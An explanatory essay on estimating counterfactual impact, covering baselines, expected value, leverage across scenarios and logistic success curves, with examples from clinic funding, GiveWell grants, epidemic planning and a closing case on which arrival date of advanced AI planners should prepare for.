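# Estimating counterfactual impact across possible futures, and the failure of imagination in strategic planning

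## What it means to make a difference

Counterfactual impact is the value of the outcome with an effort minus the value of the outcome without it. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened, or would happen, if one thing were different. The course of events without the effort is the baseline. Charities, governments, armies and companies all rely on some such estimate when they choose between plans, whether or not they write it down. Impact is hard to estimate because a plan has to work in many possible futures, only one of which will happen, and because nobody can then see how that future would have gone without the plan. Planners also suffer from failures of imagination, which means they overlook a possible future because it never occurred to them.

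Suppose a donor pays for a clinic that opens in January, treats 200 patients a month, and can use its building for five years from then. It will treat 12,000 people. Without this donor, a second donor would have opened the same clinic six months later, in July, and it would have treated 10,800 people in the remaining 54 months. The first donor's impact is the difference of 1,200 patients, or six months of treatment, rather than the full 12,000.

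In January 2022 the charity evaluator GiveWell recommended a $5 million grant to PATH, a health nonprofit, to bring the RTS,S malaria vaccine to parts of Ghana, Kenya and Malawi. Because Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, seemed likely to support a rollout in the same areas from January 2024, GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) credits the grant with bringing vaccination forward by about one year. About 69% of eligible children had all three doses in 2023, and the grant's estimated impact depends on how far that exceeds the coverage GiveWell would have expected without it.

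Subtracting what would have happened anyway can change which of two achievements made the bigger difference. Seema Jayachandran's *The Case for Counterfactual Thinking in Nonprofit Fundraising* (Center for Global Development, 2025) compares two nonprofits. One beats three qualified rivals to a $2 million government contract, and the other persuades a rich person to give $1 million that would otherwise have been spent on a bigger yacht. The contract is larger, but a competent rival would have done much the same work with it. Winning it makes the bigger difference only if the winner is at least twice as effective as the next-best bidder.

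### The nearest world without the effort

All this depends on being able to say what would have happened otherwise. The philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the now-standard account of such claims in the late 1960s and early 1970s. On their view, "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true when C holds in all the nearest possible worlds where A holds. A possible world is a complete way things might have gone, and the nearest ones are those most like the actual world. When one asks what would have happened if a glass had dropped, worlds where bubble wrap materialises around it do not count.

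In the clinic case, this account favours the July opening. In the nearest world where the first donor does not pay, the second donor still exists, has her money and wants a clinic. A world without the second donor would differ from ours in a further way that the supposition does not require.

"Most alike" needs a careful definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) describes an objection by Kit Fine. If President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war, yet a world where he presses it and a short circuit stops the missiles is far more like ours than a world in ruins. Lewis answered by ranking the criteria for similarity: first, avoiding large breaches of natural law; second, matching actual history exactly over as much of space and time as possible; and third, avoiding small breaches. Rough resemblance gets little or no weight.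 In practice, this means holding history fixed until just before the decision, changing the decision, and letting events run. A baseline built this way can end up very different from the present, so "things stay as they are" is a forecast and has to be defended like any other.

Even with those rules, "nearest" leaves room for choice. In an example from Lewis (1979), one may say that if Caesar had commanded in Korea, he would have used the atom bomb, or that he would have used catapults, but not both at once. The first claim holds Caesar's ruthlessness fixed and the second his knowledge of weapons, and which is apt depends on the context. *Why are counterfactuals elusive?* considers an everyday case, "what if Mr. Smith won the last election?", and points out that the vote count might have changed by itself, people might have voted differently, or they might have held different opinions to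 begin with. Each version changes something the speaker meant to hold fixed. Likewise, a donor who "does not fund the clinic" might have kept the money, given it elsewhere, or never heard of the clinic.

### Three baselines for one clinic

Suppose the first donor's next best idea was a mobile clinic that would have treated 900 people. With the gift as it was, 12,000 people get treatment. The impact then depends on the row one picks:

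| Baseline | Patients treated without the gift | Impact of the gift |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody funds anything | 0 | 12,000 |
| The second donor opens the clinic in July | 10,800 | 1,200 |
| The second donor opens the clinic in July, and the first donor pays for the mobile clinic | 11,700 | 300 |

The 12,000 figure measures what the clinic does, which is useful for judging whether clinics work. The 1,200 measures what the gift changed, assuming the money would otherwise have sat idle. Only the 300 bears on whether the donor chose well, because it compares the gift with funding the mobile clinic instead. If the mobile clinic could have reached 1,500 people, that figure would have been minus 300.

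Even the last row is incomplete, because the second donor now has money to spare. If she uses it to treat 2,000 people, they count on the with-the-gift side, and the 300 becomes 2,300. The correction can also lower the estimate. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) imagines a charity whose programme saves 1,000 lives but draws in $5,000 of government money that would otherwise have saved 250. GiveWell now credits the charity with 750 lives, at $6.66 of the charity's own money per life, though it used a different rule from 2014 through 2016. Dividing the credit between two donors is a separate problem. One proposal is to use the Shapley value (an actor's average added value over every order of joining).

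Philosophers who write about harm have the same disagreement. *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* (Norcross, 2025) describes an agent in front of a hundred buttons. Button 0 spares a victim all pain, button 99 causes terrible pain, and pushing nothing causes slightly more. The agent pushes 99, which leaves the victim slightly better off than if the agent had done nothing. But suppose that, had the agent been absent, a bystander would have taken over and pushed 0. Compared with being absent, the agent has done enormous harm. Norcross concludes that the context of a conversation determines which alternative is relevant. Eggleston, in *Some Acts Really Harm*, defends the standard account, on which an act can harm someone without reference to context.

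A planner can sidestep part of this dispute. Norcross remarks that once all the options are laid out and ranked, the label "harm" adds nothing to the choice, and a line of algebra bears this out. Write V(A) and V(B) for the values of two plans and V(0) for the baseline. Then

[V(A) − V(0)] − [V(B) − V(0)] = V(A) − V(B),

and the baseline drops out, provided it is the same for both. It does not drop out of a ratio such as lives saved per dollar, or of a comparison between two organisations that each picked their own. That second problem is a live one. In 2026 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, put the estimates of 22 groups that raise money for effective charities on a common footing. Among groups with roughly similar donor surveys, about 60% of the apparent difference in how much giving they had caused came from method, not from the donors.

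### Looking back, looking ahead, and the next dollar

An evaluator can estimate the impact of an effort before or after it happens. Even afterwards, the evaluator can observe only what happened and has to estimate what would have happened without the effort. By 2025, GiveWell knew that vaccination under the PATH grant had begun in Malawi in November 2022, in Ghana in February 2023 and in Kenya in March 2023, but it had to ask others when vaccination would have begun without the grant. A Gavi manager called January 2024 a conservative guess at the earliest start. Staff at the World Health Organization agreed on January but thought late 2023 was possible. GiveWell kept its estimate that the grant had brought vaccination forward by one year, and conceded that it should also have spoken to people in the three countries.

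An estimate made in advance and one made in hindsight can also differ without either being wrong. If the second donor goes bankrupt in March, then in hindsight the first donor made the whole difference, but nobody could have known that in January. The planner has to decide using the forward estimate, so it is unfair to judge the decision by the hindsight one.

Impact can also be measured as total or marginal. Total impact compares everything an organisation does with its doing nothing, while marginal impact compares a little more effort with the current amount. If one nurse can treat 200 patients a month and two can treat 280, the pair average 140 each, but the second nurse adds only 80, which is the figure that matters when deciding whether to hire her. Published figures are often averages. GWWC (Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge a tenth of their income) warns that the multiplier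 it reports measures average past cost-effectiveness, not future or marginal returns. A project can still make good use of more money when its returns are falling. *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history* makes this point about the Against Malaria Foundation, whose newly funded work in the Democratic Republic of Congo stands at roughly 16 times GiveWell's benchmark. The next project might come in at 12 times, which is still very good.

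### Probability and expected value

The donor does not know in advance whether the second donor will give. A probability expresses that uncertainty as a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). An expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A bet that pays $10 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of 0.5 × $10 + 0.5 × $0 = $5, although no single toss pays $5.

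Say the second donor is 80% likely to open the clinic in July, and that otherwise nobody will. Leaving the mobile clinic and the spare money aside, the expected impact of the gift is

0.8 × 1,200 + 0.2 × 12,000 = 3,360 patients.

Over two thirds of that total comes from the less likely case. The probabilities must be those that would hold if one took the action, written P(Y | do(X)), and they are usually rough. GiveWell reasons that it has to decide somehow, so it enters a best guess, such as 20%, for the chance that another funder would step in, and publishes a range alongside it.

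Expected value also helps where the nearest-world account gives no single answer. In *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, Pitcovski and Peet (2022) describe Ruth, who dies on the road before a junction where she would have tossed a coin. Heads would probably have led her to treasure and tails to kidnappers. The two kinds of world are equally near, so if one is worth 5 to her and the other −5, there is no fact about whether her death left her worse off. Pitcovski and Peet also argue that if physics is chancy, nearly every event has this problem, since some equally near world always contains a freak accident. This makes it hard to give one true figure after the fact. A planner deciding beforehand can weight the worlds by their chances, which makes Ruth's prospects worth 0 and gives freak accidents very little weight.

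### Why the comparison is always missing

The statistician Paul Holland gave the underlying difficulty its usual name. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, defines the effect of a treatment t on a unit u, relative to a control c, as

Y_t(u) − Y_c(u),

where Y_t(u) is the result if u gets the treatment and Y_c(u) the result if the same u gets the control. A fourth-grader who spends the year on a new arithmetic course cannot also spend it on the old one, so one of the two scores is always missing. This is the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Sometimes an assumption fills the gap. People who flick a switch and see the light come on feel that they know both values, because they take it that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. If the light had been flickering all evening, they would be less sure.

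When there are many units, statistics can get around this problem by estimating an average effect. The average effect over a population is E(Y_t) − E(Y_c), the average result with treatment minus the average result without it, and the two averages can be estimated from different units. A randomised trial assigns treatment at random, so any other differences between the groups are due to chance and each group can stand in for the other. GiveWell describes such a trial of the vaccine, a pilot that began in 2019 in which randomly selected areas of the three countries received it early while comparison areas waited. Such a trial cannot show what the vaccine did for a particular child, but the average effect is what a funder needs for a programme that will reach many more children.

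The PATH grant had no such comparison. It sped up a single rollout in the areas that had served as the control, leaving no second set of areas without the grant to compare them with. A grant in Cameroon was harder still to assess. After the American aid cuts of 2025, GiveWell considered giving $1.9 million to ALIMA, a medical charity that paid around two thirds of the health workers in two districts. GiveWell (2025) reported on its podcast that when the money stopped, health posts that had always been staffed opened only a couple of days a week. The baseline was therefore reduced care rather than none, but it was much less clear how many deaths that implied. ALIMA had some before-and-after figures from other programmes, but too much else had changed in those places at the same time, and nobody could randomise emergency care, so the researchers relied on several rough models.

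The impact of strategic efforts is among the hardest to measure. A state signs a particular treaty or enters a particular war only once, and the consequences spread so widely that no unaffected region is left to serve as a control. Trying the other option later does not help, because the situation will have changed. Estimators must rely on argument, comparison with loosely similar cases, and the opinion of people who know what the other parties would have done. These methods can produce a numerical estimate, but no later observation will show directly that it was wrong.

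Such an estimate can be wrong because the futures are given the wrong probabilities. If the second donor had been 40% likely to act instead of 80%, the clinic's expected impact would have been 7,680 patients, more than double the original estimate. The list of futures can also be incomplete. The clinic's estimate considered only two, and neither included a flood or a government hospital opening next door. The assumptions about other actors can be wrong too, since each donor may be holding back because of the other's plans.

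## Adding up impact across possible futures

The clinic donor's expected impact of 3,360 patients was a sum over two futures, and the same sum works for any number of scenarios. A scenario is a rough description of the future that covers many detailed possible worlds, and an effort's leverage in a scenario is the difference the effort would make if that scenario came about. With p for the probability of each scenario and L for the leverage in it,

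expected impact = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ,

where the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a foundation is considering paying for an epidemic fund in a country where a new virus has just appeared, and nobody knows yet how easily the virus spreads. If it spreads slowly, the health service will almost certainly contain it with or without the fund. If it spreads very fast, hardly anything will help. If it spreads at a speed in between, the chance of containment is close to even, and extra money could determine whether the health service succeeds.

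| World | Probability | Chance of containment without the fund | Chance with the fund | Leverage (percentage points) | Probability × leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.5 | 98.5% | 99% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Contested | 0.2 | 45% | 55% | 10 | 2.00 |
| Hopeless | 0.3 | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.2 | 0.06 |

The last column adds up to 2.31 points, so the fund raises the overall chance of containment from about 58.4% to 60.7%. The contested world accounts for 87% of the total, although it is the least likely of the three.

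If early data make the virus look worse, and 0.15 of probability moves from the contested world to the hopeless one, the expected impact falls by nearly two thirds, to 0.84 points, even though what the fund would do in each world hasn't changed. If the same 0.15 moves to the easy world instead, the total is about 0.89. The outlook for the country is then much better, but the case for the fund weakens almost as much as in the first case. The foundation should therefore put most of its forecasting effort into estimating the probability of the contested world. An error of 0.05 in that probability shifts the total by about half a point, while assigning 0.05 to the easy world when it belongs to the hopeless one, or the reverse, shifts it by less than 0.02 points.

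The sum also assumes that the fund does not affect which world comes about. That assumption is reasonable when the worlds differ in how easily a virus spreads. But if the foundation had divided the future into "the government acts early" and "the government acts late", the fund might have prompted the government to act early, and the table would have missed that part of its effect. In such a case, the foundation has to calculate the expected value twice, once with the probabilities if it pays and once with the probabilities if it does not, and subtract the second from the first.

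### Why leverage is highest in the middle

Leverage is often low at both ends, and a simple model of hard problems produces this pattern. In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt considers one-off problems of unknown difficulty, such as building an economical fusion reactor or settling an open conjecture in mathematics. Each problem has a difficulty D, which is the amount that must be spent to solve it, and spending less achieves nothing.

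Suppose a funder can add $20 million to the $100 million that others will spend on such a problem regardless. If D is below $100 million, the others will solve it without help. If D is above $120 million, they will fail even with the extra money. The funder's contribution determines whether the problem is solved only if D is between those figures.

How likely that is depends on one's beliefs about D. Cotton-Barratt has in mind cases where people do not know even the order of magnitude, so that, for instance, no tenfold range of difficulty holds more than 30% of the probability. As a rough approximation, the essay spreads the probability evenly over the logarithm of D, from the lowest plausible difficulty x to the highest, y. The chance of success by the time total spending reaches z is then

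ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

With x at $1 million and y at $10 billion, every doubling of total spending adds about 7.5 percentage points, whether from $2 million to $4 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion. Going from $100 million to $120 million adds about 2 points. In this example, the problem has a 50% chance of being easy, a 2% chance of being contested and a 48% chance of being hopeless.

When total spending is z, an extra dollar adds 1/(zw) to the chance of success, where w is ln(y/x), so each dollar adds less as the total rises. The next million dollars adds about 1.1 percentage points when total spending is $10 million, and a hundredth of that when it is $1 billion. If people have already spent the $100 million and failed, the low values of D are ruled out and the remaining ones become more likely. The same $20 million then has a 4% chance of solving the problem.

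The even spread is a starting point for people who know very little, and Cotton-Barratt gives cases where it doesn't apply. A task may include a large, predictable amount of unavoidable work, so any spending below the amount needed for that work is useless on its own. Or a slow method may be certain to work at a known price, in which case much of the probability should be placed at that price.

Thomas Kwa argues in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) that, if returns are logarithmic, the tractability of most solvable problems falls within a range of about a hundredfold. The baseline is a problem that a doubling of resources has a 10% chance of solving. One doubling would almost certainly solve a problem ten times more tractable, but such problems are rare. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand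 times the resources, for the same 10% chance. Kwa thinks most solvable problems are easier than that.

There are exceptions. Nobody has a plan for developing teleportation, so doubling the number of physicists working on it would probably achieve nothing. A commenter on Kwa's post gives an example closer to the epidemic fund. When COVID appeared, raising total vaccine spending from $1 million to $2 million would have been useless, because neither sum could pay to get doses to billions of people. Raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have made a real difference. Likewise, an epidemic fund too small to pay for a working response has no leverage even in the contested world, unless it draws in other money.

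### The logistic success curve

The same peak appears when one thinks in odds. The odds of success are p/(1 − p), the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. A curve of the chance of success against the log-odds has the shape of a stretched S, flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat again at the top. This is the logistic curve. Its slope at any point is p(1 − p), so for small improvements

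gain in probability ≈ p(1 − p) × gain in log-odds.

The slope is 0.25 when p is one half, and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%.

The epidemic fund follows this rule. It multiplies the odds of containment by about 1.5 in all three worlds, which adds about 0.4 to the log-odds. In the contested world, this raises the probability of containment by 10 percentage points, fifty times as much as in the hopeless world.

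Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, applies the curve to a fictional start-up in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017). The company has raised $100 million to build drones that will buy and sell goods in poor countries. Its founder, Mr. Topaz, sees no need to think about security yet. Amber, an investor, asks Coral, a security expert, for help, and argues that raising the chance of a secure system from 0% to 10% would be very valuable. Coral answers that hard work does not add ten percentage points to the chance of success for a project like this one. The odds against success might start at 1,000,000 to 1, and great tact might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1.

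That improvement adds about 0.0004 percentage points to the chance of success. Doubling even odds, from 1:1 to 2:1, raises the chance from 50% to about 67%. This is a smaller step in log-odds (0.7 against 1.6), but it adds about 40,000 times as much probability. Coral would happily look for improvements to a project that started at 15%, where multiplying the odds by about 2.4 would raise the chance of success to 30%.

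A gain of 0.0004 percentage points can still be worth having if the stakes are high enough. It would save an expected 32,000 lives if the threat were to all eight billion people alive. The drone project's stakes are far lower, so Coral advises Amber to give up on it.

Ignorance alone does not justify putting the odds against a project at a million to one. In the comments on Kwa's post, one person imagines a student who has spent 100 hours on a maths problem without success, and argues that another 100 hours would still have more than a 1% chance of solving it unless there were strong evidence that the problem was very hard. Another replies that less than 1% is reasonable for a student who has tried every method they know and cannot learn new ones. Coral has roughly that kind of evidence. The system is new, nobody has worked out good practice for securing it, and the man in charge shows no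 sign of having the necessary skill or wanting to acquire it.

### Conditioning on impact and weighting by impact

Planners have most of their leverage in the middle scenarios, so they may forget about the others. Conditioning on impact means planning as if one were in a future where one's effort can matter, and ignoring the other futures. Weighting by impact means multiplying each scenario's probability by one's leverage in it, and keeping every scenario in the sum. In *Weight by Impact* (2023), Vaniver, who writes on the forum LessWrong, recommends weighting. The choice comes up whenever a plan has to cover a range of futures, such as different possible arrival dates for advanced AI.

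Vaniver's example is the public appetite for regulating AI, on an arbitrary scale from 0 to 10. Low values are more likely, and the probability falls in a straight line to nothing at 10. Leverage is highest at 5, because with too little appetite any law that passes will be too weak, and with a great deal of it good laws will pass without one's help. The post describes the leverage by a logistic curve "with a scale of 1.5". If that number is the steepness of the curve, the leverage at x is proportional to q(1 − q), where q = 1/(1 + e^(−1.5(x − 5))), and the figures come out as follows:

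| Appetite for regulation | Share of probability | Share of leverage alone | Share of impact (probability × leverage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 64% | 18% | 24% |
| 4 to 6 | 20% | 64% | 64% |
| 6 to 10 | 16% | 18% | 12% |

Vaniver's figures for the middle band, two thirds of the impact and 20% of the probability, are close, but the impact peaks at about 4.8 rather than the post's 4.6. Statisticians usually use "scale" for the inverse of steepness. On that reading, the middle band would hold only 35% of the impact and the peak would be at 4.2, so the post almost certainly uses "scale" to mean steepness. The slip does not affect the argument.

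A planner who conditions on the middle band ignores more than a third of the available impact, and can easily forget that there is an 80% chance of ending up outside the band. They also miss that most of the ignored impact is on the low-appetite side. Leverage falls equally in both directions, but low appetite is so much more likely that it carries twice the impact of high appetite. If there is effort to spare for worlds outside the band, more of it should go to preparing for public indifference than for public enthusiasm.

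Continuing to consider the other scenarios also helps planners catch mistakes about which ones are tractable. Suppose a planner has put all their work into a scenario with a 5% chance because it looked tractable, and a scenario with a 10% chance then turns out to be just as tractable. Work on the second is worth twice as much, so it may be right to drop the earlier work. A planner who had written off the 10% scenario as hopeless would be slow to discover this.

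Vaniver adds that the chance of winning matters whenever someone cares about anything besides winning. A card player who resigns loses the game but saves time and effort. If a win is worth $100 to her and resigning early is worth $1, she should resign once her chance of winning drops below 1%. She will never resign if she thinks only about the hands in which she can still win.

### Planning only for winnable futures

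Towards the end of Yudkowsky's dialogue, Amber suggests that she should assume Coral is wrong. She reasons that if Coral is right, Amber will probably lose whatever she does, so all her wins come in worlds where Coral is wrong. She admits that she reasons this way whenever her chances look poor. Coral says that "doing it more than once is sheer madness", though she can just about imagine someone doing it once in a lifetime, for a single unlikely assumption.

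Three independent assumptions with a 20% chance each have a 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% chance of all being true. If they tend to be true together, the chance is higher, but it can't exceed 20%. If a plan would raise the chance of success by 50 percentage points in that 0.8% case, the case adds 0.4 points to the plan's expected impact, well below the epidemic fund's 2.31. Amber never does this multiplication. At each step she sees only that her plan might work if the latest piece of bad news were false.

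In April 2022 Yudkowsky returned to the theme in a post on a "Death with Dignity" strategy for the risk that advanced AI will wipe out humanity. Jeffrey Ladish summarizes the post in a reply, *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). By his summary, Yudkowsky claims that humanity is very likely doomed because nobody has a workable plan for making advanced AI safe, that people should still raise the log-odds of survival as much as possible, and that "dying with dignity" is the right frame of mind for doing so.

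Measuring impact in log-odds helps morale. When success is very unlikely, a project that improves the odds fivefold looks worthless in percentage points but is a solid gain in log-odds, so people can value it without pretending that they will probably succeed. However, the measure has to be applied to the overall chance of success. The epidemic fund adds about 0.4 to the log-odds in every world, so someone who scored it world by world would rate it as just as useful in the hopeless world as in the contested one.

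Yudkowsky also warned against planning around assumptions that are comforting but unlikely. A commenter on Ladish's reply explains that such a plan often does damage if its assumption is false, especially when several groups commit to different assumptions. The commenter adds that even if the assumption is true, the plan succeeds less often than the planner expects. Yudkowsky prefers work that remains useful when assumptions fail, so that people can use it if an unexpected opportunity appears.

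Ladish agrees with this strategy but finds the name depressing, and instead calls it "playing to one's outs," a term from the card game Magic: The Gathering. An "out" is a card that would still let a losing player win. When a player is far behind, careful moves to limit the damage usually just lead to a slower defeat, so it is better to work out which draws could still win the game and play as if one of them were coming. In real life, people do not start with a known set of possible outs, and Ladish says that playing to one's outs may mean spending most of one's time looking for them.

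Whether this repeats Amber's mistake depends on the kind of assumption involved. Ladish distinguishes assumptions that are merely comfortable from things that must go right in any successful plan. If survival needs several things to go right, it is reasonable to work on one of them, even though the others will probably fail. Suppose success needs three independent things, each with a 20% chance. Raising one of them to 40% raises the chance of success from 0.8% to 1.6%. The person doing the work need not believe that the other two will happen, but should count the gain as 0.8 percentage points, not 20, because success still depends on them.

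Joe Collman objected in the comments that a Magic player knows her outs, but in real life nobody knows all of theirs. Some apparent outs may not be real, and the ones people think of may be a small part of the total. Someone who plays only to the outs they have noticed may ruin others without realising it. In the sum, their plan would then have negative leverage in scenarios that are missing from the list or that fall under a catch-all for "something not on this list". Another commenter pointed out that one of the outs may be that things are less bad than they seem, in which case a player does better with ordinary good moves than with a desperate gamble.

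Ladish replied that finding outs is very hard, but that "dignity" doesn't make it easier. Ladish expects that in most worlds where humanity succeeds, some people worked out what could succeed and pursued it. Ladish did not know of any outs at the time, and was working on things that an out would probably require. This answer leaves the two sides close to agreement, because work that many different outs would need is fairly safe even if one's list of outs is wrong. But this approach does little to guard against people who are sure they have found the only out.

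Ladish thought the shortage of people trying to make good plans was a bigger problem than dangerous plans. A commenter replied that doing great damage is much easier than solving the problem, so a few reckless readers could outweigh many sensible ones. Ladish accepted the concern, but suggested that people drawn to rash and destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, and gave the cult Aum Shinrikyo as an example. Even so, the cult's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people.

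There is little evidence on which slogan leads to better work. Ladish was very confident that "dying with dignity" was counterproductive for Ladish personally, but much less sure about its effect on anyone else. The other evidence in the exchange comes mainly from one researcher, who told Ladish that constant pessimism had hurt their motivation, and from several commenters who preferred one phrase or the other. Yudkowsky's institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), later shifted its effort, saying in its 2024 strategy update that policy and communications would probably rank above research from then on.

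Another commenter on Ladish's post raised an objection that applies even to someone who knows every out. In most games any win is better than any loss, but that is often untrue outside games. A drastic measure might be worth the harm it does if it improved the chance of survival by 2%, but not if it did so by only 0.02%. Like a player who never resigns, someone playing to their outs would take the measure in both cases if it were the best out available, and the harm would fall on other people too.

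### When conditioning is safe

Conditioning on one scenario ranks plans correctly when they differ only in that scenario. If plans A and B have the same leverage everywhere except in the contested world, the difference between them is p(L_A − L_B), where p is the probability of the contested world and L_A and L_B are the plans' leverage in it. The sign of that difference does not depend on p, so we can rank the plans without estimating p. For example, a doctor choosing between two treatments for an illness the patient may not have can ask which works better on the illness, provided the treatments are equally harmless and cost the same. The same reasoning applies to two designs for a field hospital that would stand empty unless the virus turned out to be of the contested kind.

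The ranking can go wrong once the plans differ elsewhere. Suppose the foundation could spend the money in any of these ways, with leverage in percentage points:

| Plan | Easy (0.5) | Contested (0.2) | Hopeless (0.3) | Expected impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original epidemic fund | 0.5 | 10 | 0.2 | 2.31 |
| A drug trial | 0.5 | 8 | 3 | 2.75 |
| A rushed vaccine | −2 | 12 | 0 | 1.40 |

A foundation that judged the three plans only by their impact in the contested world would rank them in the reverse of their overall order. It would put the rushed vaccine first, but that plan is the worst overall because in the easy world, which is the most likely, its side effects frighten people away from measures that would have worked. The drug trial would come last, though it is the best overall because a drug might still help when the virus is everywhere.

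Conditioning also misleads when the money could go to something unrelated. Suppose that containing the virus would save 100,000 lives, and that the same money spent on malaria nets would save 1,500 for certain. With an expected impact of 2.31 points, the original fund saves an expected 2,310 lives, more than the nets. After the early data cut its expected impact to 0.84 points, it saves an expected 840, fewer than the nets. A foundation that looked only at the contested world would count 10,000 lives both times, and would keep paying for the fund even after the nets became the better choice.

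## A worked case: which arrival date of advanced AI to plan for

In the epidemic example, containment was worth 100,000 lives in every scenario. In many real plans, the value of success also depends on the scenario. This problem is severe for people who plan for advanced AI. They do not know whether AI that outdoes humans at nearly everything will arrive in one year or in thirty. Their money and effort will achieve more in some of those futures than in others, and avoiding a disaster early may leave a better or worse world than avoiding one late. In 2026 several of them tried to estimate all three factors.

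### What kind of world a rescue saves

*Which World Gets Saved* (Trammell, 2018) considers catastrophes, such as human extinction, that would reduce the value of future civilisation to about zero. Preventing one makes a difference only in worlds where it would otherwise have happened, and those worlds may be worse than average. Prevention may therefore be worth less than the expected value of the future, which is the value people usually give it.

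Trammell's example is human violence. Perhaps people will grow steadily more peaceful until war disappears, or perhaps some anger and impulsiveness will always remain, so that mass torture and world wars keep coming back. Trammell gives no figures, but invented ones show the effect. Suppose the future is worth 100 if people can become peaceful and −100 if they cannot, and that the peaceful hypothesis is 80% likely. The expected value of the future is then 60. An asteroid is equally likely to hit either kind of world, so deflecting one saves a future worth 60 on average. Nuclear war is more likely in the violent world. If an effort to prevent it would make the difference in 1% of peaceful worlds and 10% of violent ones, then the chance that a world it saves is violent is

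(0.2 × 0.10) / (0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 71%,

and the saved future is worth about −43. The argument doesn't need a future that is worse than nothing. If the violent future is worth 20, preventing the war saves a future worth 43 and deflecting the asteroid saves one worth 84, so both are good but one is about twice as good.

Several readers doubted the example. One argued that human nature can change, so a narrowly avoided war would be evidence of how people behave now, but very little evidence of how they will behave in a thousand years. On this view, relying on Trammell's argument is like letting a child keep a gun because any accident would prove the child had always been reckless. Trammell agreed that this was a good objection to the example, but replied that a near-catastrophe could also be evidence about other things, such as where technology is heading. Another reader pointed out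 that a nuclear war could start by accident, in which case it would be little evidence about violence. Trammell agreed that preventing nuclear war might therefore not differ much from deflecting asteroids.

In 2022 Lukas Gloor wrote that the reasoning seemed to apply in many places, but it was unclear whether it had ever led to a useful conclusion. Gloor also suspected that it was a mistake to imagine only the worlds where one's own contribution is decisive, which would be conditioning on impact. Weighting scenarios by impact avoids this mistake, but the leverage in each scenario must now reflect the value of success as well as how much the work changes its probability.

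### Three dates and two kinds of impact

Trammell had described the argument to the philosopher Will MacAskill, who said it was new to him. MacAskill and Mia Taylor later used a similar idea in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note for the research organisation Forethought. They compare how much good people could do in three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each scenario is.

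In the 2027 scenario, an American company develops advanced AI first, progress then accelerates very rapidly, and governments have had little time to prepare. In the 2035 scenario, people have had another decade to get used to AI, and China has a substantial chance of leading. In the 2045 scenario, the United States and China are about equally likely to lead, and progress after automation is probably slower.

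Let P be the chance of avoiding a takeover by AI, and V the value of the future if people do avoid one. On the scale given in *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, the version of the note on the Effective Altruism Forum, V is 0 if the future is no better than a takeover and 1 if it is the best achievable. Taylor and MacAskill separate two ways to raise the product P × V:

- lowering the risk of takeover, which is worth (change in P) × V;
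- improving the future if there is no takeover, for example by preventing a coup carried out with the help of AI, which is worth P × (change in V).

They estimate that V is 30–50% higher in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, and 55–90% higher than in the 2045 one. Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore have more impact in the 2027 scenario only if they could cut the risk there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points.

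Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately clear that bar. Few others would have time to contribute before 2027, and there would be more risk left to remove. Funders, by contrast, would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well without time to start organisations or train people. By 2035 they would have more projects to fund, and perhaps a period when they could hire any number of human-level AI researchers still under human control. Funds can also grow in the meantime. The community that Taylor and MacAskill have in mind has grown by 10–25% a year, a rate that would multiply its resources two to six times over the eight extra years. They therefore advise funders to plan for dates nearer 2035.

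They tentatively recommend that people trying to improve the future, rather than prevent takeover, plan for the 2045 scenario. Such work is wasted if AI takes over, and they think a later arrival makes takeover less likely because people will know more and have more warning. They could not tell whether a later arrival would also make the future easier to improve. People concerned about AI would have had longer to learn what helps, but would probably have less influence over its developers.

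### How Forethought made its numbers

Taylor and MacAskill each estimated V by multiplying four probabilities, on the assumption that nearly all the value lies in futures close to the best possible. Each probability assumes that there has been no takeover and that the earlier conditions in the list hold. Taylor's figure comes first in each cell:

| Condition | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
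| No tiny group controls nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people in power have good enough values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| People reflect well and bargain well | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Product | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.16 / 0.042 |

The products in the last column differ slightly from the published ones, which are 0.14 and 0.043. Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.157. With that correction, the future is worth roughly 60–75% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2045 one, instead of 55–90%.

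The first row has the clearest derivation. Taylor thinks that if AI arrives by 2027, the United States has an 85% chance of gaining a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, and China a 10% chance. A group of fewer than 20 people would then seize control with a probability of 22% in the American case and about 50% in the Chinese one. The total risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24%. For 2035 the same sum gives about 20%, because a coup in the United States becomes much less likely. For 2045 it gives about 27%, because Chinese dominance becomes much more likely. (Taylor entered 25%.)

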